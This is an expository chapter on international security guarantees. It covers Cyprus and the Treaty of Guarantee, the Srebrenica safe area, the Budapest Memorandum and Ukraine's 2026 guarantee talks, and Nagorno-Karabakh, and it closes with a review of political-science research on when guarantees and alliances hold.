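The European Court of Human Rights has never decided whether the invasion was lawful. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, owned land in Kyrenia that she could not reach. In 1996 the Court held Turkey responsible for denying her access, because its many troops in the north gave it effective overall control there. The Court found that Loizidou still owned the land, regardless of the northern authorities' constitution, and that it did not need to rule on the intervention itself. Turkey paid her compensation in 2003, five years after the Court awarded it.

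In 2001, in a case brought by Cyprus, the Court found Turkey responsible for many continuing violations, including its failure to investigate the fate of missing Greek Cypriots and its refusal to let displaced people return to their homes. In 2014 the Court awarded €90 million for the relatives of the missing and for Greek Cypriots still living in the north, but Turkey refused to pay.

A 2010 decision was more favourable to Turkey. The Court ruled that displaced Greek Cypriots must first take their claims to a property commission in the north, and that after so many years it could not order Turkey to return every house regardless of who lived there. These rulings gave individuals a remedy that the Treaty of Guarantee had not provided, but they left the troops and the dividing line in place.

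### What the guarantee did, as each community sees it

For Greek Cypriots, the treaty gave a much stronger neighbour a legal pretext to invade. All three guarantors failed them within a week: Greece organised a coup, Britain stood aside and Turkey occupied territory. Nor could Greek Cypriots end the danger by complying with the treaty, because Turkey launched its second offensive after the coup had failed. *How Cyprus paid the price of vague wording*, an opinion piece in the Cyprus Mail, says Article IV was the main reason Makarios was reluctant to accept the Zurich terms. Many Greek Cypriots also regard the settlement as imposed, because Greece and Turkey worked it out before Makarios could negotiate.

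Turkish Cypriots date the failure to 1963. The majority dismantled a constitution that three states guaranteed, and for more than ten years no guarantor restored it. Thousands of Turkish Cypriots lived in enclaves, at times under blockade, while other states still recognised a government in which they had no share. They had good reason to think that Sampson would treat them worse. On this view, Turkey's soldiers protected them after treaties and peacekeepers had failed to, and Turkish Cypriots have not suffered organised killing since 1974.

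In *Cyprus shouldn't become Crete*, Adasoy (2026) uses the history of Crete to argue for keeping Turkey as guarantor. The great powers made Crete autonomous in 1898 and later withdrew their troops. Greece annexed the island in 1913, and its remaining Muslims had to leave in the population exchange of 1923.

The two accounts are largely compatible, because each concentrates on the years in which its own community suffered most. The threat of Turkish intervention protected Turkish Cypriots in 1967, and the landing in July 1974 helped bring down Sampson. But the August offensive gave Turkish Cypriots security by expelling a far larger number of Greek Cypriots, and it left the Turkish Cypriots dependent on Turkey in a state that almost no country recognises.

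### Crans-Montana, 2017

A UN plan for a federation, put to referendums in April 2004, would have kept the Treaty of Guarantee and allowed reduced Greek and Turkish contingents to stay. About 65 percent of Turkish Cypriots voted for it and 76 percent of Greek Cypriots voted against it, many of them because of these security terms. A week later Cyprus joined the European Union, still divided, although Mendelson had argued that Article I of the treaty forbade membership because it would unite Cyprus with Greece, among other states.

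Later negotiators came closer to replacing the guarantee. They reconvened at Crans-Montana in Switzerland on 28 June 2017, with all three guarantors present. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on his mission of good offices in Cyprus* (2017), one set of talks covered territory, property and power-sharing, and another covered security. Negotiators in each set did not want to make concessions until the other set had made progress.

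António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the parties that the existing guarantees, in particular the unilateral right of intervention in Article IV, were "unsustainable". He proposed a new security system and a body to monitor the agreement, in which the old guarantors would have a role. The prime ministers of the guarantor states were to settle any remaining questions about troops.

The Greek Cypriots and Greece wanted the right of intervention to end and the Turkish troops to leave on a fixed timetable. Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots wanted some troops to stay, with a review years later. Both sides faced a commitment problem. Turkish Cypriots would have to trust a majority that had abandoned power-sharing once before if the troops left first, while Greek Cypriots would have to live with an army that had already seized a third of the country, and that they could not force out, if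 the troops stayed.

The talks ended after a dinner on 6 July. The UN report says the parties had nearly agreed on power-sharing and had moved closer on security, but lacked the trust and determination to finish. It adds that some parties had hinted at concessions on guarantees in confidential meetings, but only as part of a complete package, so the concessions bound nobody when the package failed. The Turkish Cypriot Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected this even-handed account and blamed the Greek Cypriots' refusal to compromise.

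### The talks in late 2026

Turkish Cypriots elected Tufan Erhürman as their leader in October 2025, and contacts with the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, became more regular. Erhürman wants a fixed timetable for any new negotiations. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* says he also asked for a UN guarantee that the embargoes on Turkish Cypriots would end if the Greek Cypriots walked out. His community gained little from voting yes in 2004, and the guarantee would give it something if talks failed again.

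Guterres visited the island in July 2026. He announced that both sides and all three guarantors had agreed to hold another enlarged meeting, but only after adequate progress, Xinhua reported in *UN chief announces plans for new enlarged meeting on Cyprus issue* (2026). On 9 November the two leaders agreed to add two crossings to the existing nine on the dividing line. The UN envoy, María Ángela Holguín, wants them to tackle the rotating presidency first, according to Cyprus Mail's *Holguin* (2026).

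The dispute over the guarantee remains unresolved. Turkey keeps more than 35,000 troops in the north, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said in November that it was time to accept two separate states, as Hadjicostis reported in *Ethnically split Cyprus' rival leaders agree to 2 more crossings* (2026). In July the Turkish Cypriot foreign minister ruled out any arrangement requiring Turkey to give up its guarantor rights, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Cyprus vows to preserve Türkiye's guarantor role* (2026). DW's *Can UN chief's initiative kickstart resolution for Cyprus?* (2026) reports that the Greek Cypriot government hopes the European Union can change Turkey's position by offering better trade terms, easier visas and access to defence funds.

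Guterres has called both leaders to New York for a meeting on 10 December (Garantzioti 2026, *Ο ΓΓ του ΟΗΕ συγκαλεί τριμερή για το Κυπριακό στις 10 Δεκεμβρίου*). The Greek Cypriot government wants the enlarged meeting held before Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, according to SigmaLive's *Κυπριακό* (2026).

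## Promises to protect since 1990: Srebrenica, Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh

In three cases since 1990, outside powers did far less than the people relying on them expected, unlike Turkey, which went far beyond what its guarantee allowed in Cyprus in 1974. The United Nations declared the Bosnian town of Srebrenica a safe area in 1993 but failed to prevent its capture two years later. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory and received promises from three states in 1994, but one of those states later invaded it. Russian peacekeepers arrived in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and within three years almost every Armenian there had fled.

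### The safe area at Srebrenica

When Bosnia left Yugoslavia in 1992, Bosnian Serb forces drove Bosniaks, or Bosnian Muslims, out of most of the country's east. Srebrenica held out and filled with refugees. In March 1993 General Philippe Morillon, the French commander of UN troops in Bosnia, told a crowd there that they were under UN protection and that he would never abandon them.

In Resolution 819 of 16 April 1993, the Security Council demanded that all parties treat Srebrenica as "a safe area which should be free from any armed attack", but it did not assign anyone to enforce this. The Council soon added five more safe areas, including Sarajevo and Goražde. Resolution 836 of 4 June then instructed UN troops "to deter attacks against the safe areas" and allowed them, "acting in self-defence", to use force in reply to bombardments or armed incursions. NATO aircraft could support them. The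 drafters avoided the words "protect" and "defend", and governments disagreed about whether the troops were allowed to fire if Serb forces attacked a safe area but not the troops.

UN commanders estimated that they needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks through strength alone. The Council authorised a "light option" of 7,600, which relied on the threat of air strikes and the warring parties' consent. Even these troops took about a year to arrive.

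An agreement of April 1993 required Srebrenica's defenders to hand their weapons to the UN. They gave up most of their heavy weapons, many of which no longer worked, but kept rifles and continued to raid Serb villages. The Serbs kept their tanks and artillery around the enclave. Partial disarmament therefore weakened the Bosniaks without satisfying the Serbs.

By July 1995 the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica had shrunk from about 600 soldiers to 400, because the Serbs would not let men return from leave. They also blocked fuel and other supplies, so the Dutch patrolled on foot.

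### July 1995 and the inquiry of 1999

The Serbs attacked on 6 July. The defenders asked the Dutch to return the weapons they had surrendered, and the Dutch refused. Serb troops overran the UN observation posts and captured dozens of Dutch soldiers. The battalion asked several times for air support, but senior UN officers hesitated, partly because the Serbs had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage after NATO air strikes in May. On the afternoon of 11 July, two Dutch aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill their captives and shell the refugees, and the air attacks stopped. General Ratko Mladić's troops took the town the same day.

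More than 20,000 people, mostly women, children and the elderly, fled to the Dutch base at nearby Potočari. Serb soldiers separated the men from their families and put the women and children on buses. On 13 July the Dutch made more than 300 men leave the base. Thousands of others tried to walk through the hills to Tuzla, and the Serbs captured many of them. In all, Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys, most of them within a few days. Two international courts have ruled that this was genocide. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court estimated that about 350 men who had been inside the base would have had a 10 percent chance of surviving if they had been allowed to stay, so it held the Netherlands liable for 10 percent of the losses suffered by their relatives.

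Kofi Annan, who had headed UN peacekeeping in 1995 and was now secretary-general, published the UN's inquiry in November 1999. It found that the Dutch had fired warning shots but had never aimed directly at the advancing Serbs. It said events might have gone differently if they had, but noted that the Dutch had only about 150 lightly armed fighting men against some 2,000 Serbs with armour and artillery. It criticised the Security Council for providing too few troops, and the UN staff for clinging to impartiality and resisting the use of air power. It concluded that the UN had failed through "error, misjudgement and an inability to recognize the scope of the evil".

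The later history of Goražde suggests that the missing troops were not the whole explanation. Ten days after Srebrenica fell, Western governments threatened a heavy air campaign if the Serbs attacked Goražde, and that enclave survived. NATO began bombing Serb positions across Bosnia on 30 August, after a shell killed 43 people at a Sarajevo market. By then UN soldiers were leaving places where the Serbs could easily seize them, and a Croatian offensive had weakened the Serbs. Still, a credible threat of air strikes would probably have helped Srebrenica more than another few hundred peacekeepers, who might have become hostages.

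### What Ukraine gave up and what it received

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, with 176 intercontinental missiles and more than 40 heavy bombers to carry them. Only Russia and the United States had more. The short-range nuclear weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Russia would dismantle the strategic warheads too. In return, Ukraine would receive fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money and promises about its security. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

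Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed those promises in Budapest on 5 December 1994. In the Budapest Memorandum, the three powers undertook:

- "to respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine";
- to refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
- to refrain from economic coercion;
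- to seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless Ukraine attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state;
- to consult if any question arose about these commitments.

If Russia invaded Ukraine with conventional weapons, the Budapest Memorandum required the United States and Britain only to consult. The guarantors of Cyprus also had to consult first, but each could then act alone, a right the memorandum does not include. After a nuclear attack, the memorandum's signatories had to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council, where Russia could have vetoed it.

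Ukraine had asked for guarantees, which to American officials implied a commitment to fight. According to the American negotiator Steven Pifer, neither President Bush nor President Clinton was prepared to make that commitment, and officials doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty containing it. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that normally means "guarantee", so the Americans put on record that everyone should read it as the English "assurance". Ukraine's negotiators therefore knew that the United States was not promising to fight, but many Ukrainians who read the memorandum in their own language did not.

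The assurances were still worth having. In July 1993 the Russian parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol for Russia, but in December 1994 Russia's president signed a promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

### The responses in 2014 and 2022

Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea in late February 2014, and Russia annexed it on 18 March. Ukraine called for consultations. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March, but Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, did not attend, although he was in the city. President Vladimir Putin had suggested the day before that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Neville Chamberlain used much the same argument in March 1939 to drop his promise to Czechoslovakia, and it is no better an excuse for Russia, which had itself carried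 out the invasion.

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, but President Barack Obama declined to send weapons, and the United States did not approve the sale of anti-tank missiles until December 2017. Britain and the United States had met their obligations under the memorandum's wording by respecting Ukraine's borders themselves and attending the meeting.

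On 19 February 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, President Volodymyr Zelensky said at a conference in Munich that Ukraine had requested consultations three times without success. If a fourth request failed, he said, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole 1994 settlement. Russia launched a full-scale invasion five days later and vetoed another resolution the day after that.

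This time the two Western signatories gave far more than the memorandum required. They trained and armed Ukraine's forces and shared intelligence, but did not send troops to fight. By 2024 the US Congress had approved about $175 billion in war-related spending. Countries that had not signed the memorandum, such as Poland and Germany, also sent large amounts of aid, so the memorandum probably had little to do with the signatories' support. Pifer has nevertheless argued that it gave the United States a particular reason to help.

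### Whether Ukraine could have kept usable weapons

In 1993 the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent. He thought Ukraine could not defend itself against Russia with conventional forces, and that no state, including the United States, would give it a meaningful guarantee. His prediction about guarantees has held up well.

His critics doubted that the nuclear weapons on its territory gave Ukraine a deterrent. Moscow held the launch codes. The missiles were built to reach America, so many were poorly suited to targets in western Russia. The warheads needed regular servicing, and Ukraine had no plant for making new ones or enriching uranium. Its economy was also collapsing, and the Western governments whose money it needed had made disarmament a condition of good relations.

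But Ukraine had guards at the sites, experienced nuclear scientists, and a factory in Dnipro that had built some of the missiles. With money and perhaps a few years, its engineers might have bypassed the codes or rebuilt some of the warheads. Mariana Budjeryn, who has studied the Ukrainian archives, considers this option difficult and costly but not impossible.

The delay itself would have been dangerous, because Russia would have had the motive for an early attack that Fearon described and several years in which to act on it. Ukraine did not trade away a working deterrent in 1994, because it did not have one. It had material from which it might have made one, and other governments wanted that material badly. Ukraine might have obtained firmer terms, but the United States would probably never have promised to fight for it, whatever Ukraine offered.

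### Russian peacekeepers in Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh is a region inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders. Armenians made up most of its population and had governed it since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan recovered much of the territory in a six-week war in autumn 2020. The leaders of Armenia, Azerbaijan and Russia ended that war with a statement that took effect on 10 November.

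The statement provided for 1,960 Russian soldiers "with firearms", 90 armoured personnel carriers and 380 other vehicles. They would be stationed along the front line and the Lachin corridor, the only road still linking the region to Armenia, while Armenian forces withdrew. The peacekeepers would control the corridor, and Azerbaijan promised to guarantee the safety of people, vehicles and goods on it. The deployment would last five years and renew automatically unless Armenia, Azerbaijan or Russia gave six months' notice to end it.

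Russia never explicitly promised to protect the Armenian inhabitants, and the three governments never agreed on a mandate stating when the peacekeepers could use force. The inhabitants had to infer from the peacekeepers' presence that they would be protected, and Azerbaijan could lawfully have ended that presence in November 2025.

Azerbaijan began testing the arrangement almost at once. In December 2020 its forces took two villages that the Armenians still held and captured dozens of Armenian soldiers. On 12 December 2022, Azerbaijanis who described themselves as environmental protesters blocked the Lachin road, with evident support from their government. The Russians did not clear it, although they and the Red Cross brought in some supplies. In February 2023 the International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan to ensure free movement along the road. Azerbaijan instead set up its own checkpoint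 in April. From mid-June it stopped almost all deliveries, and by late summer people were queuing overnight for bread.

Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh on 19 September 2023. The Russian peacekeepers stayed out of the fighting, though Azerbaijani fire killed several of them. They helped arrange a ceasefire the next day, under which the local Armenian forces disarmed. Azerbaijan offered the inhabitants equal rights as its citizens, but few believed the offer after nine months of blockade, and no outside power was offering to enforce it. More than 100,000 people, nearly the whole population, left for Armenia within about a week. A UN team that arrived on 1 October heard that between 50 and 1,000 Armenians remained. The last Russian troops left in June 2024.

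The war in Ukraine explains Russia's inaction better than the Kremlin's argument does. The war occupied Russia's army, and sanctions had made trade through Azerbaijan and with its ally Turkey more valuable to Moscow. Even without the war, Russia might not have fought Azerbaijan over Karabakh, since its peacekeepers had done little about the villages lost in December 2020. The Kremlin argued that Armenian prime minister Nikol Pashinyan's recognition of Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan in October 2022 had changed the peacekeepers' position. But Russia had always recognised the same borders, and its duty to control the corridor did not depend on who owned the land.

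### The guarantees on offer to Ukraine in December 2026

Ukraine is now negotiating for firmer security commitments than it received in 1994. Its European partners have published an outline of theirs, and the United States has proposed its own guarantee. Neither is in force, because both depend on a ceasefire or peace agreement that Russia has not accepted.

The European plan comes from the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European states that formed in 2025. Officials from more than 30 countries backed it in Paris on 6 January 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Allies Pledge 'Robust' Security Guarantees After Russian War Ends* (2026). The Coalition of the Willing's *Paris Declaration* (2026) has five parts:

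- Members would join a proposed American-led mission to monitor the ceasefire and sit on a commission that decides who has broken it.
- They would go on arming Ukraine's forces, which would remain "the first line of defence and deterrence".
- A European-led multinational force would help rebuild those forces and deter attack by air, at sea and on land.
- Members would make binding commitments to support Ukraine if Russia attacked again.
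- They would extend cooperation on training, weapons production and intelligence.

The force would deploy only at Ukraine's request and after a "credible cessation of hostilities". That day, France and Britain signed a separate declaration of intent with Zelensky to send the force, the Kyiv Independent (2026) reported.

A new Russian attack would trigger the fourth part, but the declaration leaves the response open. It "may include" military capabilities, intelligence, diplomacy or more sanctions, so a government could keep its word by imposing sanctions alone.

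Reuters (2026) described the Paris meeting as the first time the United States had backed the coalition's pledge, but the final text shows that this backing was limited. European Pravda's *US commitment to aid Kyiv against renewed Russian aggression removed* (2026) compared the final text with a draft that committed the United States to support the multinational force if it came under attack. The published declaration mentions only "the proposed support of the US", and the United States is not formally a party to it. An apparently earlier text by the Coalition of the Willing, on a Polish government website, also refers to coalition forces "inside Ukraine and in the region", a phrase the final version omits.

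In November 2026 the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine restated the plan in Berlin, saying that "robust and legally binding" guarantees must be in place once a ceasefire begins. The January declaration had said the guarantees "will include" the force and the commitment to respond to an attack, but the German government's *Joint Statement* (2026) said only that they "could include" both. At the time, the force was holding exercises, mainly in Poland.

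At the same meeting Jared Kushner, one of President Donald Trump's envoys, said that Trump was ready to consider a guarantee modelled on Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all but lets each decide what help to give. *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026) reports that American negotiators have privately ruled out stationing troops or building bases in Ukraine. Zelensky has told allies that he does not understand what the American commitment would mean without them. He wants the commitment in writing now and in force for decades, while Washington wants to put it in the final peace agreement.

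Zoria (2026) reports in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* that Kushner has also said any guarantee would go to Congress and should be unlikely ever to be used. A vote in Congress would be an improvement on 1994, when the Clinton administration did not ask the Senate to approve the Budapest Memorandum. It would make the promise harder for a later president to disown, but it would not settle what the United States had promised to do.

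Some NATO governments fear that a vague guarantee could damage the alliance. If Russia attacked Ukraine again and the response was weak, Moscow might conclude that NATO's own Article 5 was also weak. NV's *NATO allies conflicted over U.S. proposal on Ukraine security guarantees* (2026), summarising a Politico report based on six NATO diplomats, adds that some allies consider full membership the clearest solution, while others, including the United States, still oppose it. Zelensky says Washington did offer membership, on the condition that Ukraine give Russia the rest of the Donbas.

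Russia's position is also in dispute. Kushner said on 19 November that Moscow was comfortable with guarantees based on Article 5. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, rejected even a "quasi-membership" of NATO and said Russia would discuss guarantees only once Ukraine accepted that it could not join, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine must rule out NATO membership before discussing security guarantees, Russia says* (2026).

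Under the European plan, foreign troops would arrive only after a ceasefire, which gives a Russian government that wants to keep them out a reason to go on fighting. But if they did arrive, they would stand behind a large and experienced Ukrainian army. The defenders of Srebrenica had handed in most of their heavy weapons, and the Armenians of Karabakh had only a small force. Ukraine would need less from its guarantors than either of them did, as long as the peace terms did not limit its army and its partners kept supplying it.

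On 1 December Zelensky said that the American and European sides had jointly confirmed "specific options" for the guarantees (Basmat, 2026, *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says*). Neither side has published these options. Three days later, European, NATO and Ukrainian officials reviewed progress on the guarantees with American envoys. In the *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the European, NATO and Ukrainian participants called on Russia to agree on a date for talks.

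## When guarantees hold: research since the 1990s

Srebrenica and Nagorno-Karabakh show how guarantees can fail. Since the 1990s, political scientists have compared large numbers of civil wars, peacekeeping missions and alliances to try to find out how often guarantees fail.

### Walter's 41 civil wars

Walter studied the 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Eight, about a fifth, ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years, whereas negotiators resolved 55 percent of the wars between states. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars. In six of these, an outside power guaranteed the parties' safety, and all six settlements lasted. Only two of the other 11 wars with serious talks ended in a lasting settlement.

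The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Neither side in either war had an organised army of its own to disband. Once the two sides had agreed terms, they bought the loyalty of the generals in Colombia and the tribes in Yemen, so nobody had to spend time disarmed and exposed.

Carrying out a peace settlement was often harder than agreeing on its terms. *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (Walter 1999) counts 13 wars in which the enemies reached a settlement, and in five of them they failed to carry it out. In Uganda in 1985, the government and the rebels agreed to share power and form a joint army, and asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada to police the ceasefire. Britain and Canada declined, and the war resumed.

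Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Ethnic wars ended in settlements slightly more often than other wars (three out of 12, against five out of 29), and half of the successful settlements had no mediator. Long and bloody wars were more likely to end in a settlement. Once talks had begun, however, a military stalemate helped them succeed, while the war's length and death toll made no difference.

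### Interest, force and resolve

Walter argues that a guarantee is credible only if the guarantor meets three conditions. It must have its own interest in keeping the promise, such as an alliance, investments or old colonial ties. It must be willing to use force and strong enough to punish whichever side cheats. It must also show its resolve in a way that is hard to fake, for example by stationing troops where an attacker would have to confront them.

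In Zimbabwe in 1979, Britain sent about 1,200 Commonwealth troops to the camps where rebel fighters assembled. The troops could not have defeated the Rhodesian army, but an attack on the rebels would have been an attack on them too. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, called the arrangement "really vital". The Dutch soldiers at Srebrenica were in a similar position, but the Serbs took some of them hostage. A small force deters an attack only if the attacker expects the troops' governments to send more.

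The size of the guarantee depended on how much power the treaty left the weaker party. Sudan's rebels settled in 1972 with little more than a personal promise of safety from Haile Selassie, emperor of Ethiopia. But the treaty gave the south its own government, its own tax revenue, and half the officers and soldiers in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, about 14,000 American troops backed a vague deal to share cabinet posts.

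A guarantor did not have to be neutral. White Rhodesians thought Britain favoured them, and this seems to have made them more confident that they would survive under majority rule. Walter was more doubtful about international organisations as guarantors, because a single wavering member can make the guarantee look weak.

### Objections to the findings

Six guaranteed settlements is a small sample, so small changes in classification matter. In 1979, Guinea, Benin and Congo were to send a peacekeeping force to Chad, but it did not arrive on time and the settlement collapsed. Walter counts Chad as a war without a guarantee, although her weakest category of guarantee requires only a public promise. Counting Chad as guaranteed would reduce the success rate from six out of six to six out of seven.

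Dwyer makes a related criticism of Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), which covers 72 civil wars and reaches much the same conclusion. The book counts a guarantee only if the promised troops arrive, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the troops. The difference matters to a weak party, which has to decide whether to disarm when it has only the promise.

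Five years is also a short time in which to test a settlement. Most historians date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990, but Walter treats it as settled in 1976. Sudan's war resumed in 1983, after the government had dismantled the south's autonomy. In Zimbabwe, the Commonwealth force left in 1980, and in 1983 government troops began killing thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, most of them from the Ndebele minority. These guarantees helped protect armed groups while they disarmed, but did much less for minorities afterwards.

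A more basic objection is that outside powers may offer guarantees only where peace is already likely. Walter answered it by looking only at the 17 wars that had talks, and found almost as strong a link between guarantees and success. She also found that negotiating parties often settled their political differences first and then argued about who would protect them, which they would have had little reason to do if guarantees made no difference. The second answer is more persuasive, because even among wars with talks, guarantors may have chosen the easier cases.

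Toft, in *Peace through Security*, questions whether negotiated settlements are the best way to end civil wars. She finds that wars are much more likely to restart after a settlement than after a military victory, because settlements offer former enemies benefits but seldom threaten them with harm if they cheat. An armed guarantor could supply that threat. Even a lasting peace may not protect a minority, however, since a victory can leave the defeated group at the winner's mercy.

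### What later work on peacekeeping found

Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) examined whether peacekeepers go to the easy cases. According to Dwyer, they tended to go where peace was harder to keep in the 94 ceasefires Fortna studied. Fortna also found that peace lasts longer where peacekeepers are present. If they start with the harder cases, a simple comparison of countries with and without them understates how much they help.

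Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that scholars should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and study how, when and why it does. Ratner, in a commentary on their review, writes that there is consistently less violence against civilians in conflicts with peacekeepers, often much less. According to Paris (2014), better financed and better armed forces are more effective. All these findings are averages, and a single case can turn out far worse, as Srebrenica did.

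There is less agreement that peacekeepers help enemies reach a final settlement. *Peacekeeping: A Barrier to Durable Peace?* calls that idea more wishful thinking than reality. Cyprus supports this view, since UN troops have helped keep the peace there for decades without a political solution. Their presence may have reduced the pressure to settle the dispute by making it less dangerous.

This research mostly measures renewed war and killing. It has little to say about the schools, citizenship and property that filled the League's petitions.

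### Why guarantors make promises

Dwyer counted 138 guarantees in civil wars between 1989 and 2014. She distinguishes monitoring ("transparency") and enforcement guarantees from support guarantees, in which outsiders help carry out an agreement, for example by running the camps where fighters hand in their weapons.

| Guarantor | Transparency | Support | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
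| United Nations | 19 | 33 | 12 | 64 |
| Regional organisations | 21 | 7 | 28 | 56 |
| Individual states | 7 | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 47 | 41 | 50 | 138 |

She attributes the differences mainly to each guarantor's capabilities. The UN has long experience of complex missions, while many regional organisations can call on their members' troops more quickly.

Dwyer then compared these cases with the far more numerous ones in which a plausible guarantor offered nothing. Guarantees were more likely when a war was killing many people or the country traded heavily with the rest of the world. An ethnic war raised the odds of a guarantee about sixfold. Direct talks between the parties multiplied the odds by 3.5, and a signed peace agreement nearly tripled them.

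These results only partly support the argument that guarantors choose easy cases. Guarantors take on wars in which fear keeps the parties from settling, but stay out when the parties seem to prefer fighting. Comparing wars with and without guarantees could therefore overstate or understate the effect of guarantees.

Dwyer found no clear link between a guarantor's military spending and its willingness to make a promise. Some guarantors promise what they cannot deliver. Under pressure to be seen to act, the Security Council authorised 500 observers to monitor a ceasefire in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a country the size of western Europe, and about 5,000 troops to protect the observers. Dwyer judges this far too few, and member states did not supply even that many.

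### How often allies keep their word

Allies usually promise to help each other, whereas a minority has little to offer its guarantor in return. But like a minority, an ally relies on a promise that its partner may later prefer to break, and historians have much better records of wars between states than of broken promises to minorities.

Studies from the 1980s found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) objected that those studies ignored what each treaty promised. Some treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and others require only neutrality or consultation. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1971, the United States was allied with Pakistan, but its promise under that treaty covered only communist aggression, though it had made Pakistan a separate promise in 1959.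 Leeds, Long and Mitchell found that states honoured the actual terms of 74.5 percent of the alliances tested by war between 1816 and the end of the Second World War.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used the same approach but continued to 2003, and found a rate of only 50 percent overall and 41 percent for defence pacts. Most of the difference came from the later period, since the rate was 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards.

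Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, doubts the finding that allies became so much worse at keeping promises after 1945. The method behind it tests an alliance only when war breaks out, and wars between states have been rarer since 1945. It also counts a promise as kept only if the ally joins the war, so sending weapons or moving a fleet does not count. On this measure the United States honoured none of its alliances after 1945, although most of them survived. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, revised the data again and put the rate at which allies kept their promises over two centuries at about two-thirds. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with several members, but traced that result to a few closely related cases.

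These rates can be misleading. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances each have a 90 percent chance of holding, and the other 20 have a 30 percent chance. The average is 78 percent, but if aggressors can tell the alliances apart and attack only the weak ones, historians will observe a rate of 30 percent. Nieman and Gibler describe the opposite distortion, in which alliances between democracies look reliable because many democracies are in peaceful regions where nobody tests their promises.

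*Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, a 2003 article by Leeds, finds that states are more likely to break an alliance if their power or their way of making policy has changed since they signed it. This is a risk for any permanent guarantee, because such changes become more likely over time. Poland stopped cooperating with the League after 15 years, and Russia was far stronger in 2014 than when it signed the Budapest Memorandum.

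### Fearon on minorities in new states

James Fearon's paper *Ethnic War as a Commitment Problem* (1993) uses the founding of new states to explain why a minority would start a war it may well lose. A new government has yet to build up its army and police, so the minority's chance of breaking away may never be better. This is another case of the commitment problem, in which the majority is the side growing stronger.

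In a simplified version, independence is worth 1 to the minority, whose chance of winning a war falls from p₁ now to p₂ later. The minority loses c by fighting at either time. If it waits, the majority need only offer it enough to prevent a later revolt, which is p₂ − c, or nothing if that is negative. The minority's members could also emigrate, which is worth e to them. The minority therefore fights now if p₁ − c exceeds each of 0, e and p₂ − c.

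Suppose the minority has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now (p₁) and a 0.2 chance later (p₂), and would lose 0.1 by fighting (c). Fighting now is then worth 0.4 to the minority, and waiting only 0.1. If the majority would also lose 0.1 by fighting, it too can expect 0.4 from a war now. A settlement that gave the minority 0.45 and the majority 0.55 would be better for both, but only a guarantor could make the minority believe that it would last.

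Fearon's main example was the Serbs of Croatia, who rebelled in 1991 as Croatia was leaving Yugoslavia. His argument also helps explain why many minorities never fight. In late 1918 the Germans of Bohemia declared that they belonged to Austria, but they barely resisted when Czechoslovak troops arrived, because they had almost no chance of winning. The Croatian Serbs had weapons and support from the Yugoslav army and from Serbia, which raised their chance of winning (p₁). Support from an outside patron can therefore make war more likely, although an outside guarantor could prevent it.

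### Can protection provoke the danger?

Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Erin Jenne's *Ethnic Bargaining* (2007) describes something similar among minorities in central and eastern Europe. When a kin state or another patron seemed ready to support them, they raised their demands, even if their government was willing to compromise. Without a patron they usually asked for less, even under a repressive government. The Hungarians of Vojvodina, in northern Serbia, had good reason to fear Slobodan Milošević in the 1990s but, with little encouragement from Hungary, never demanded independence. If a patron encourages larger demands and then fails to act, the minority faces an angry government alone.

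In a 2008 article on humanitarian intervention, Alan Kuperman argued that rebels in Kosovo attacked Serbian police partly because they expected the reprisals to bring in NATO. NATO began bombing in March 1999, but Serbian forces drove some 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo before withdrawing that June.

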